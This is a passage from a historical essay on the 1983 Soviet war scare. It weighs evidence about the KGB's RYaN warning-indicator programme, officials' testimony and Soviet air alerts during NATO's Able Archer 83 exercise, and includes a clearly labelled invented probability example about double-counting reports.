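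Nate Jones, in the same collection, thinks the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than the shortened list Gordievsky published does. RYaN watchers learned of two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war, which were a real part of American planning. The CIA was also drawing up its own list of warning signs for station chiefs to monitor. The National Security Archive judges that many of the February tasks would have been very poor guides, but that watching missile depots, communications lines and the people who made nuclear decisions might have given real warning.

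The larger difficulty was that the United States could have attacked without showing most of the signs on the list, such as blood drives and full car parks. Schaefer and colleagues point out that about a third of its strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and the rest could be ready at short notice. The KGB and the Stasi would have preferred a document recording a political decision for war, but they had no source who could get one, so they watched for outward signs. As late as 1986 the Stasi reported that it still had no such source.

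The KGB and the Stasi had good agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures and crisis management system. NATO had designed the system to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence, but the two services concluded that it could serve an attack equally well. Accurate information about NATO's procedures did little to reassure them, because the procedures were compatible with either purpose.

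### From the station to the centre

Gordievsky said that officers had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it, so headquarters was alarmed by the reports it had requested and asked for more. The rule made some sense, since an officer in London could not know whether a rumour matched something a colleague had seen in Bonn. But such a rule works only if someone at the centre knows which reports the sender disbelieved, compares them with reports of nothing unusual, and discards those that prove unfounded.

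Some RYaN reports seem to have reached the Politburo quickly. Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in the Washington station who complained about how much time the programme took, wrote that information from RYaN cables went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. If he is right, leaders could see the reports before the computer system was finished. His memoir gives no reason to think the reports changed their minds.

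The PFIAB report describes a computer that sounds far more advanced. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the board's account of a model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators that agents reported from abroad. According to the model, Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984. Jones, Blanton and Harper think the information probably came from Gordievsky.

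A figure of 45 percent measures relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The board wrote that the effort was meant to warn Moscow when the United States had achieved decisive military superiority. That would be a warning of war only to someone who assumed that the United States would attack once it was superior. Andropov may have assumed this, but the computer's output could not have shown that it was true.

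Colom Piella thinks the board confused two systems. In his view, the model that compared national strength belonged to the Defence Ministry and was in use years before RYaN started, while RYaN's own computers were at KGB headquarters and probably never worked fully. He acknowledges that he cannot verify this from the German files. Fischer's account of the 1981 estimate also complicates his explanation, because in that account the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a program to compare the two blocs. The KGB could have had both systems. Either way, the 40,000 factors are poor evidence that a machine was calculating the risk of attack during Able Archer.

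Headquarters did not build up its central staff until July 1984, when Viktor Chebrikov, the KGB chairman, created a division to assess warning signs around the clock. The KGB set aside 300 posts for the work but had trouble finding qualified people, and by August it had filled only about 50. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of foreign intelligence, discussed the reforms with Wolf that month and raised "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf added a note to the record that somebody had to keep checking whether a given development really amounted to a crisis.

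East Germany's minister of state security, Erich Mielke, made RYaN an "absolute priority" for the Stasi in February 1985. His officers then needed more than a year to set up a situation centre. They also had to find faster ways of hearing from agents, who usually passed on information at secret meetings or left it in hiding places. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the catalogue's 292 indicators, to varying degrees. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would mean that an attack was coming.

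The programme continued after the tension that produced it had eased. A monthly summary from September 1987, with a title about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack, covered the elimination of NATO's intermediate-range missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, ended RYaN in November 1991. He said it had been reduced to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

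### An invented example

The lack of weights matters because warning signs are easy to add up wrongly. The numbers below are invented, and nothing in the known files suggests that the KGB made such a calculation.

Suppose an analyst in Moscow starts the week thinking there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the West is preparing an attack. A station then reports heavy night traffic at a missile depot. The analyst estimates that such traffic would appear in 90 percent of weeks when the West was preparing an attack and in 10 percent of peaceful weeks. Out of a million weeks like this one, the West would be preparing an attack in 100, and 90 of those would show the traffic. So would 99,990 of the 999,900 peaceful weeks. The West would therefore be preparing an attack in only 90 of the 100,080 weeks with traffic, or about 0.09 percent, which is about nine times the analyst's starting estimate but still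 very unlikely.

Suppose London, Bonn and Brussels all report the traffic after hearing of it from the same journalist. An analyst who treats these reports as three separate observations multiplies the odds by nine three times, or by 729 in all, and gets a probability of 6.8 percent, which is high enough to alert a general. The correct probability is still about 0.09 percent, because the second and third reports only repeat the first.

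In an exercise week, the traffic might appear 80 percent of the time even without an attack. Seeing it then barely raises the estimated probability of an attack, because the traffic is almost as likely in peace.

| Case (starting estimate 0.01%) | Sign appears if the West is preparing an attack | Sign appears if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary week, one report | 90% | 10% | 0.09% |
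| Same rumour from three stations, counted as independent | 90% each | 10% each | 6.8% |
| Same rumour from three stations, counted once | 90% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Exercise week, one report | 90% | 80% | 0.011% |

A KGB analyst had reason to object to the last row. The February directive warned that the West might attack under the guise of manoeuvres or training, so he might reasonably have begun an exercise week with a higher estimate, perhaps 0.1 percent. But he should have made that adjustment only once. The traffic would then have raised his estimate to just 0.11 percent, because he would have expected to see it in any exercise.

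The duty to report makes each report less informative. If stations pass on every alarming rumour, reports of traffic might arrive in half of all peaceful weeks rather than a tenth of them. A report would then be less than twice as likely under attack as in peace. At the one-in-ten rate, if a station looks for the traffic and finds none, the analyst should cut the estimated odds of an attack ninefold, but cannot do so if the station reports only bad news. The number of indicators adds to the problem. If each of the 226 that the Stasi could cover had a one in ten chance of showing up, about 23 would show up in an average quiet week.

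### Research project or working alarm

The PFIAB believed that anxious Soviet leaders demanded more reporting through RYaN, and that the reports made them more anxious. It called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" and considered RYaN a major factor in how Soviet officials saw Able Archer. Gordievsky had described much the same cycle, but he was probably the board's source for at least part of what it knew about RYaN. The two accounts should therefore not count as independent, for the same reason that applies to the three stations in the example.

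Miles answers that no such alarm system existed in November 1983. An East German defence ministry memorandum of February 1983 describes RYaN as a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation", which Miles explains was about using computers in intelligence analysis. The KGB ran it from a research institute, not from its operational directorates, and until early 1985 officials regularly called it a "problem" to be solved. When the KGB presented a list of criteria in 1983, Mielke complained that it was too narrow. That October, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. Colom Piella adds that by then the KGB had collected seven binders of possible indicators but had not settled how to select or weight them, or who would lead the project. Miles dates the final list of 292 indicators to 1986, while Schaefer and colleagues find the same number in a KGB catalogue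 of 1984 to 1985. Both dates are after Able Archer.

Officials also doubted that the computers would ever work. East German intelligence noted how often similar Soviet plans had failed. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Communist Party's international department, remarked that American systems had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought that Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own systems. Miles concludes that Soviet leaders would not have trusted such a project enough to launch a pre-emptive strike based on its warnings.

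This is a strong reply to Taylor Downing's claim that RYaN had persuaded the KGB and the political leadership to put nuclear forces on maximum alert. It is weaker against the milder claim that RYaN reports made Soviet officials more nervous, because reports could have done that without a computer. In the conversation where Kryuchkov said the central decisions were still open, he also told Wolf that the KGB had given "a few assignments" to some of its stations abroad, which had to report on them every two weeks. His remark matches the February directive and supports Gordievsky's claim that reporting by hand had begun. But it also suggests a more modest effort than Gordievsky described, since Kryuchkov mentioned only a few assignments and some of the stations.

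Colom Piella, who largely agrees with Miles, considers why headquarters sent its stations instructions if RYaN was still only a project. He suggests that the KGB may have wanted data to test its indicators, but concedes that the German files do not explain it. His suggestion fits the tasks on shelters and blood banks, which would have provided a baseline. It is less convincing for the fortnightly reports on the offices that would run a nuclear war. A researcher might want such data too, but under the directive, officers had to look out for an actual decision to attack, and those in London could not have known that they were part of a trial.

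By his dating, stations received another cable on 5 November, two days before the exercise proper. It listed signs such as manoeuvres, alerts at bases, changes in communications and the use of protective equipment, all of which an exercise like Able Archer could produce. Colom Piella considers the timing a coincidence, since the cable did not mention Able Archer or ask for extra vigilance during the exercise. There is better evidence for this cable than for the urgent telegram that Gordievsky remembered from a few days later, which nobody has found.

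The German files show that the Stasi did not start systematic collection for RYaN until 1985, so the KGB's most productive ally was not supplying the programme in 1983. They also show that the programme expanded from 1984, whereas Gordievsky thought it wound down. The files contain little about the KGB's own reporting. East German foreign intelligence destroyed most of its records as the state collapsed, and Colom Piella found no exchange between the two services about RYaN between November 1983 and August 1984. He reads this gap as a possible pause, but the records may instead have been lost.

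Military intelligence is a larger gap in the record. According to Fischer, the Warsaw Pact's military intelligence chiefs made RYaN the main topic of their 1983 annual conference and gave the highest priority to signs of a surprise attack. The GRU would have collected most of the evidence that mattered during an exercise, such as alerts at bases and movements of weapons, but its archives are closed. The Stasi files mainly cover the civilian side of the effort.

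The files do not show whether the new division of 1984 was a response to something that went wrong the previous November. Schaefer and colleagues raise the possibility, and Shapkin and Wolf's shared concern about false signs would fit it. Colom Piella doubts it, and the record of Shapkin and Wolf's meeting does not mention Able Archer. The surviving monthly summaries begin in August 1986. One covers Able Archer 87 and notes calmly that NATO "simulated" the change from peace to war. No such report from November 1983 has been found.

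## What Soviet-bloc leaders and officers said, then and later

Without RYaN reports from that November, historians rely on what Soviet and allied officials said and wrote at the time, and on what they told interviewers years later. Those officials were often talking about different things. An official could believe that the United States would go to war sooner or later without expecting it that month, or fear an accident without thinking that anyone in Washington wanted war. Suspecting that Able Archer itself might hide an attack is a further step, and being ready to strike first because of that suspicion is a much bigger one. Writers on the war scare often use evidence for one of these claims to settle another. Torigian makes a similar distinction when he asks how much "kindling" had built up by 1983 and how powerful a "match" the exercise was.

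### Andropov to allies and visitors

On 11 July 1981, less than two months after telling the KGB's conference to watch for a nuclear strike, Andropov told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said the Americans did not build factories and palaces to destroy them, and wanted to become so strong that they could call check and then checkmate without a fight. He then added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles omits that sentence and concludes that Andropov trusted the Americans to understand the risks. The National Security Archive includes it and concludes that he thought a Western attack was at least possible, which he probably did. But Andropov was speaking to an ally whose spies he needed, and whom he thanked at the same meeting for supplying a NATO manual. He had reason to make the danger sound urgent but described a slow contest for superiority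 instead, which is some evidence that he believed what he said.

Dobrynin remembered Andropov as more frightened. He wrote in his memoirs that none of the Soviet leaders he had served believed an attack could come at any moment, with Andropov the "probable exception". According to Dobrynin, Andropov believed while still head of the KGB that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war, and warned in a very private conversation that one should expect anything from Reagan. Andropov had also told Mielke about preparations for war, so the two accounts are closer than they look. They differ on whether he expected a surprise attack, and on that point the 1981 record deserves more weight than Dobrynin's tentative judgment.

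In January 1983 Andropov told the leaders of the Warsaw Pact states that it was hard to distinguish American blackmail from a genuine readiness "to take the final step". A few days later, in the conversation about drunken sergeants, he told Vogel that the Americans had sometimes fired rockets at flocks of geese, and that such a rocket could lead to war if it landed on Soviet territory. He added that the Soviet Union would answer NATO's new missiles by aiming more of its own at West Germany. Vogel was running for chancellor in an election two months away, so Andropov had something to gain by frightening him.

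On 2 June Andropov received Averell Harriman, who had been the American ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War. Harriman came as a private citizen, but Shultz had asked him to assess Andropov and the State Department had supplied his interpreter. According to Harriman's notes, which Jones published, Andropov opened by saying that there were "indeed grounds for alarm". He alluded to nuclear war four times and warned that the administration might be moving towards a dangerous "red line". He said war might come through miscalculation rather than evil, and he called that danger the two countries' common foe. Harriman, who had negotiated with Stalin, came away thinking that Andropov's worry was real. Soviet officials kept a fuller transcript of the meeting.

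The working notes of a Politburo meeting on 4 August make Andropov's sincerity harder to judge. He told his colleagues to use every lever on NATO's governments and parliaments to obstruct the missile deployment, and called for "diplomatic propaganda actions" to that end. Later that month he warned eight visiting American senators that without an agreement the threat of nuclear war would inevitably grow. He may have been using a fear he really felt, so the notes do not prove that he was pretending. But they make his warnings to Westerners weaker evidence of what he believed than his remarks to Mielke.

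Andropov spoke of accidents mainly to Western visitors, so the same doubt applies to whether he really feared them. Still, he described the danger in similar terms to people as different as Vogel and Harriman. The fear was also reasonable, since on 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist.

### Ustinov's article and the staff papers

In October 1983 Ustinov told the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers in Berlin that the new NATO missiles were meant for a first strike, a "decapitation strike" against the leadership. He was describing what the missiles would make possible once they arrived. Soviet specialists believed that the Pershing II could fly 2,500 kilometres, far enough to reach Moscow, although the United States gave its range as 1,800. According to Miles, when the ministers met in November they spoke unusually frankly about the coming era of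 Western superiority, but never considered that NATO might strike first.

On 19 November, eight days after Able Archer ended, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that it was getting harder to tell NATO's exercises from "a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". The National Security Archive treats this as an admission of alarm by a member of the Politburo. But the article appeared three days before the Bundestag voted on the missiles, and Ustinov used it to argue that Soviet forces had to be better prepared and better equipped. He also stressed that the exercises kept growing and said that 300,000 people had taken part in Autumn Forge. But in September the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, had told his country's leader, Erich Honecker, to expect 250,000, down from 410,000 in earlier years. The article is good evidence that Ustinov knew about the exercises and disliked them, but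 poor evidence that they had frightened him the week before.

Colonel L. V. Levadov's review in the General Staff's journal in February 1984 opened with Ustinov's warning, so it is not independent of Ustinov's article. Levadov also attributed the difficulty of telling training from preparation for aggression to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suspects that he used the phrase as cover for criticising the Soviet military. He may also just have been repeating the Western press. The Archive (2025) has since quoted the sentence without the attribution. Levadov discussed Able Archer 83 by name and in detail, and he noted that NATO had begun to rehearse "limited" nuclear war more often. He and his colleagues had evidently followed the exercise closely, but he did not record what they thought while it was going on.

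The allied staff papers are much calmer. Hoffmann told Honecker on 14 September that the exercise would unfold as in previous years, and he presented it as a way for the United States to bring its allies' armies further under its control. A longer East German paper set out the script in advance, from the Warsaw Pact's use of chemical weapons to five days of limited nuclear strikes. It attributed the step to nuclear war to the aims of the exercise, not to NATO's actual view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on the autumn's exercises. The report correctly described NATO as practising how to consult governments about nuclear release and checking that its command posts were ready to carry out the decision. Warsaw Pact analysts had written in much the same way about the exercises of 1980 and 1981.

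Miles relies heavily on these papers, which are the best evidence that Warsaw Pact staffs knew what Able Archer was. But none of them was written during the exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November. Hoffmann briefed Honecker nearly eight weeks before it began, and the Czechoslovak report dates from 1984. The longer East German paper is also a forecast. Its title refers to Wintex/Cimex 83, a war game that NATO held early in 1983, but Miles explains that Warsaw Pact observers regularly treated that exercise and Able Archer together. An analyst who in September expected a routine exercise could still have been taken aback in November by the new message formats and the simulated climb through the alert stages.

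Ordinary Soviet citizens were worried. KGB officers gave talks in Ukraine on the need for vigilance and collected questions from their audiences. People in Lvov, Poltava and other towns asked whether a third world war was a real possibility. After the Soviet Union shot down flight 007, some Ukrainians compared the times to 1939 to 1941. The KGB had just been telling people to be on their guard, so it probably caused some of the fear it recorded.

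### The Politburo in September and November

The Politburo held an emergency session on 2 September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. With Andropov absent, Konstantin Chernenko, who later succeeded him, chaired the session, and the members frankly discussed how the incident would affect relations with the West. They returned to the subject on 8 September. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CPSU CC Politburo Session, Korean Air Flight 007* (1983), a translation of the draft minutes, the discussion is largely about how to handle the press. Chernenko told his colleagues that the main thing now was to hold a successful press conference, and they approved the resolution without objection. Ogarkov faced the reporters the next day.

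Soviet officials seem to have believed their basic claim that the aircraft was on a reconnaissance mission. On 19 September Kryuchkov told Mielke privately that they had been "absolutely convinced" of this and would not have shot it down had they known it was carrying passengers. He had little reason to lie to Mielke about this, although he would not have wanted to admit to an ally that Soviet air defence had blundered.

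The Politburo's next meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business, such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. On 24 November it discussed the economy and the danger that Honecker would resent Moscow's improving relations with West Germany. It also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace, reversing the order Andropov had given in the spring. Miles argues that leaders who had just been through a nuclear scare would not have behaved like this. The decision about aircraft is his best evidence, since leaders who feared a surprise attack would hardly have relaxed the rules for air defence then.

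Jones and the National Security Archive answer that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, where he summoned generals and advisers, and that the important conversations took place there rather than in the Politburo. Ogarkov later described him as fully engaged in leading the country and its defence. Miles objects that a member of Andropov's security detail, interviewed in 2007, remembered no emergency visits, and that most of the people Andropov would have summoned later denied that there had been a scare. He adds that the Politburo had met without Andropov over flight 007 and could have done so again. These points make a secret discussion of nuclear war very unlikely. They do less to rule out that Ustinov or Ogarkov mentioned the exercise on an ordinary visit, and that Andropov worried about it but nobody took notes.

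### Gordievsky's telegram and Rupp's answer

Gordievsky's story reached the public in four versions. The journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd told it in 1988, in a chapter without citations, and wrote that the Kremlin had come close to pressing a "panic button". Gordievsky then told it in two books with the historian Christopher Andrew, one of them a collection of KGB documents, and again in his 1995 autobiography. The decisive evidence would be the telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, which is still missing. Viktor Cherkashin, then serving in the KGB's Washington station, did not recall seeing it. None of the documents that Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYaN with Able Archer.

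Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications" meant to raise Gordievsky's standing in the West. He said the General Staff would not have told its secrets to a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. Although a defector gains from having an important story, Gordievsky was telling his British handlers about growing paranoia in Moscow while he was still a spy, before he defected. According to Fischer, the British later debriefed him 150 times, took 6,000 pages of notes and found no significant inaccuracies. Later documents also support his account of Andropov's speech of May 1981 and the directive of February 1983.

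Miles prefers Mark Kramer's explanation that KGB agents reported the kind of rumours that surround any nuclear exercise and that Gordievsky later misinterpreted them. That is plausible, though as hard to check as the telegram. Even if the telegram was exactly as Gordievsky remembered it, headquarters was asking its stations which of several explanations was right, because somebody in Moscow suspected that the exercise might hide an attack. Gordievsky was more restrained in Ben Macintyre's 2018 book about his career, describing the exercise as a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

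Another CIA source, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked closely with the KGB on RYaN, said his Soviet colleagues were obsessed with the parallel between 1983 and 1941, when Germany attacked by surprise. He thought the feeling was almost visceral. His account supports Gordievsky's on the general mood in the KGB, but he was not describing the week of the exercise.

Rupp, the Stasi's agent at NATO headquarters, said long afterwards that his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he told them he saw no sign of it. In a 2015 interview he added that the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Rupp could know what his handlers asked and what he replied, but he could not know from Brussels what anyone in Moscow believed, and by 2015 the story of the war scare was famous. A German court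 had convicted him of treason, so he also had an interest in appearing as the man who had calmed things down. Any errors in his account may not show up in the surviving documents, because the Stasi shredded much of its archive in 1989 and, as the historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out, tended to spare papers that made its agents look like competent peacemakers.

### What the generals and diplomats remembered

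Most of the other testimony comes from three sets of interviews. In 1990 Don Oberdorfer of the *Washington Post* conducted interviews for a book on the end of the Cold War. Between 1990 and 1994 John Hines and his colleagues at the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, questioned former Soviet defence officials about nuclear strategy. In 2007 Taylor Downing's company interviewed Russians and Westerners for the television documentary *1983: The Brink of Apocalypse*. Other witnesses wrote memoirs or spoke to historians.

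| Witness | Position in 1983 | When he spoke, and to whom | What he said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergei Akhromeev | First deputy chief of the General Staff | 1990, Oberdorfer; 1990 or 1991, Hines | Felt no immediate threat of war; did not remember the name Able Archer |
| Andrian Danilevich | Chief adviser to the General Staff on nuclear doctrine | 1990 to 1994, Hines | Great tension and some frightening situations, but nobody expected a strike |
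| Geli Batenin | General Staff officer under Akhromeev | 1993, BDM | The tensest time since 1962; did not fear imminent war |
| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee defence official | 1993, BDM | The early 1980s were "a pre-wartime period" |
| Viktor Yesin | Missile forces headquarters, responsible for SS-20s | 2007, Downing's company | Knew that it was an exercise, but could not wholly exclude a strike |
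| Georgii Kornienko | First deputy foreign minister | 1990, Oberdorfer | Able Archer never came to his attention |
| Anatolii Chernyaev | Analyst in the party's International Department | Published discussion, 1996 | There was no real fear of a nuclear attack |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | Politburo member | Reported by the historian Raymond Garthoff, 2015 | The matter never reached the Politburo |

Jones warns against taking "I don't remember Able Archer" as proof that nothing happened, because Soviet officials usually thought of the whole autumn series of exercises as Autumn Forge. He cites Akhromeev, who did not remember Able Archer but told Oberdorfer that the most dangerous NATO exercises had been Autumn Forge and Reforger. This is a fair reason to discount a denial like Kornienko's. It gives less reason to discount Akhromeev's, since he had the right exercises in mind and still said that he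 had felt no immediate threat. At least some people in Moscow also knew the name Able Archer, since Levadov had used it in the General Staff's journal.

Akhromeev said that in 1983 he and many people he knew thought the United States was pressing for world supremacy and might one day start a war. He said this as an adviser to Gorbachev, when relations with Washington were good, so he had no reason to exaggerate his old suspicions. He is one of the best witnesses to the fear of eventual war, but his testimony also counts against the idea that anyone expected one in November 1983.

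The General Staff's officers had reasons to present themselves as calm, since few would want to tell a Pentagon contractor that a NATO staff exercise had frightened them. Danilevich thought that the KGB might have overstated the tension because its people were "generally incompetent in military affairs", though soldiers often say this about spies. But Batenin gave a concrete reason for his confidence. Soviet operators listened to the signal that NATO sent every hour to check its nuclear release circuits, and he believed that they would have recognised a real release order. Kryuchkov, from the rival KGB, supported him on this in 2007. Akhromeev's remark about not briefing the KGB is also a reason for caution about the soldiers' denials, because if the two services shared so little, the generals could not have known how worried the KGB was.

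Kataev was the most alarmed of the group, and recalled that his department had organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. He was talking about the early 1980s as a whole, and especially about the Pershing II. He thought the only possible target of these missiles was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

Yesin followed the exercise from day to day, with updates every six or eight hours. He recalled that senior officers were nervous, and he was confident that Ogarkov had been in the armed forces' protected command post at its climax. But he had also served in Cuba in 1962 and thought the tension had been worse then. Both sides of the debate over the scare have quoted him selectively. Miles cites his statement that commanders knew NATO was only exercising but omits his qualification that they could not fully rule out a strike. According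 to Barrass, Downing's documentary used Yesin's remarks about deploying missiles and left out less alarming ones. Of the military witnesses, Yesin gives the clearest account of the idea that Able Archer might have hidden an attack, and he thought it improbable.

The civilians' denials differ in their value as evidence. Gorbachev and Chernyaev later helped end the Cold War and would have benefited from saying that their predecessors had nearly caused a nuclear war, so it is significant that neither did. But in 1983 Gorbachev was responsible for agriculture and the economy, and Chernyaev was a party analyst outside the military chain of command. Kornienko was better placed to know. Sergei Tarasenko, another Foreign Ministry official, said that Kornienko had once shown him a KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might attack Soviet command centres. Kornienko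 could have seen such a paper without hearing of the exercise, and without believing the KGB.

### Readiness to strike first

Some former officials said that Soviet plans allowed for pre-emption. Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years working on missiles, told Hines in 1993 that pre-emption was the basic Soviet position, and accused the Americans of having the same one. Hines conceded that the United States had studied how much less damage it would suffer if it struck first. General Valentin Varennikov, who had served on the General Staff, wrote in his memoirs that the exercise Zapad-83 had rehearsed a pre-emptive strike for the first time since the Second World War. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces acted after obtaining reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack.

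Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, gave the interviewers a different account. He said the plan was to launch Soviet missiles once an attack was under way. Because the planners assumed that the American silos would be empty by then, he said, the missiles would be aimed at other military targets, such as airfields, ports and command facilities, and at transport networks and fuel supply lines. The General Staff may have kept both options. In public, the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a pledge that Andropov praised to his allies in January 1983.

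None of these men said that anyone had considered a first strike during Able Archer. Yesin, whose missiles were on alert, said that they "didn't have to get close to the launch". Soviet doctrine required the Politburo to take part in a decision to pre-empt. A serious discussion would therefore have involved a good number of people, and none of them has described one. The National Security Archive, which argues that the danger was real, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

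Varennikov's scenario depended on reliable information, and the false alarm of 26 September is the closest thing to a test of what Soviet officers would accept as reliable. Miles reasons that officers who constantly expected an attack would have challenged Petrov when he dismissed the satellite warning. Torigian thinks the incident may reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does, if this account of it is right. But the incident involved only one duty officer on one night, and its details remain controversial.

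### What the closed archives could settle

Andropov and Ustinov, whose opinions matter most, died in February and December 1984, before interviewers could question them. Historians would need the papers that Andropov's aides brought to the hospital to understand his state of mind during the exercise, but nobody outside the Russian state has seen them.

Soviet records that remain closed could resolve some of the disputes. The KGB's file of outgoing telegrams would show whether headquarters sent the message that Gordievsky remembered, and in what words. The General Staff's duty logs and the GRU's daily summaries would show how Ogarkov's officers interpreted NATO's signals as they came in. The allied papers cannot show this because they were written too early or too late. Some Politburo records also remain secret. The Russian government is unlikely to release much of this material, partly because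 it may reveal methods of command and intelligence that the government still uses. Some Soviet papers that Jones has published are no longer open to researchers in Russia.

Archives in the other former Soviet republics have filled some of the gaps. Andropov's speeches of 1981 survived in Kyiv because the Ukrainian branch of the KGB kept copies of what Moscow headquarters sent it. But headquarters would have had little reason to send Kyiv a copy of an urgent telegram to its stations in Western Europe, or a record of what the General Staff was telling Ogarkov.

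## What Soviet forces did in November 1983: intercepts and alerts

Because the General Staff's logs remain closed, historians have to reconstruct the Soviet military reaction mainly from American intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued reports on it on 4 November and 2 December 1983. Neither is public, but Perroots summarised both in a memorandum when he retired in 1989. The PFIAB covered the alerts at more length a year later, and the State Department has published long, partly censored extracts from its report. The board had access to all the American intelligence files and had probably read the same two NSA reports, so its agreement with Perroots adds little confirmation.

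Britain has released less, and the published part of its March 1984 report describes NATO's exercise but not the Soviet response. In 2015 Jones and colleagues were still trying to obtain most of a British study on the detection of Soviet preparations for war.

### Two air armies on alert

At 1900 GMT on 2 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* identifies their parent formation as the 16th Air Army. According to Perroots, the NSA reported that command posts had to keep extra staff on duty around the clock. Each regiment also had to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that this meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied equally across East Germany, but he did not know whether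 it did.

The aircraft on alert were supposed to carry a pod for jamming enemy radar. A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave its pods off because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance, and apparently got permission. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was loading live weapons for war, in a combination it had never carried before. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is slight.

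According to the NSA's second report, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had put all units of the 4th Air Army in Poland on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". This is the most alarming statement in the published record, but it comes from one report, issued three weeks after the exercise, and applies only to Poland. Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, wrote that the squadrons in East Germany also had orders to load nuclear bombs, but Perroots wrote only that those aircraft were to be armed.

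| Date in November | Force | What it did | Source | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the 1st | Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish collection units | Concentrated on the exercise | PFIAB, via State Department | One report |
| From the 2nd | Fighter-bombers in East Germany | One armed squadron per regiment at 30 minutes' readiness | NSA report of 4 November, via Perroots | PFIAB gives the same readiness time, probably from the same intercepts |
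| From the 2nd | 4th Air Army, Poland | Prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons | NSA report of 2 December, via Perroots | One report for the nuclear preparations |
| No date given | Unnamed delivery units | Received nuclear weapons by helicopter | PFIAB, via State Department | One report, heavily censored |
| 3rd or 4th to 10th | Soviet air units facing central Europe | Stopped flying, except for intelligence missions | PFIAB and Perroots | Two accounts, probably not independent |
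| No date given | Strategic and naval aircraft, among others | Flew more than 36 intelligence missions, some over the Norwegian and Barents Seas | PFIAB, via State Department | One report |
| About the 9th | MiG-23 fighters at a base in East Germany | Stood armed on air defence alert | Overhead photographs, via Perroots | PFIAB agrees |
| During the climax of the exercise | Missile forces, including SS-20s | Went on "heightened combat alert" | Yesin's interview, via National Security Archive | A second interview describes a limited alert |

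The helicopter flights are the hardest item to assess because the lines just before that item in the board's report are still secret. Readers cannot tell whether the board was describing observed flights, an intercepted order, or an inference.

The alert in East Germany began on the evening of 2 November, five days before the exercise proper. The board wrote that the Soviets expected Able Archer to take place some time between 3 and 11 November, which would explain the timing. The title of the NSA's December report may help explain the dispute over the exercise's dates, because it gave the dates 2–11 November straight after the name of the exercise. If the NSA meant them as the dates of the Soviet alert, a British analyst could easily have taken them for the dates of the exercise.

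Yesin said that the missile forces went on combat alert, that their commander, Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, constantly received news of the exercise, and that the alert was lowered afterwards. Miles cites another interview from 2007 as evidence that some long-range missile sites raised their readiness and practised launches, but never came near the level required for war. However, the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, written by two American officials in reply to Perroots, states that no Soviet strategic forces except the air units had adopted a high alert. Either American intelligence missed the missile alert or the alert was too slight to attract notice.

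### What Perroots knew when he advised restraint

Perroots was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, based at Ramstein in West Germany. He read the NSA's first report on the morning of 5 November and discussed it with his analysts. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the real alert level of their forces, which he had the authority to do. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but there was "insufficient evidence" to justify raising it.

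Perroots did not know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, which the NSA reported four weeks later, or about the halt in flying. American intelligence noticed the halt only around 9 November, when photographs showed the armed MiG-23s. Some of the most sensitive intercepts also never reached the intelligence centre at Börfink, which supported air commanders in Europe, because the NSA did not send them there electronically, a problem Perroots later fixed.

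The CIA officials, however, wrote that the Defense Department's warning system had shown air units in both Poland and East Germany on high alert, and that Perroots had advised restraint despite this evidence. Perroots wrote that the alert had never registered in that system, and the PFIAB also found that it had set off no alarm there. Perroots's version is more convincing because the detailed report on Poland did not exist until December.

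He later admitted that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the rest. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

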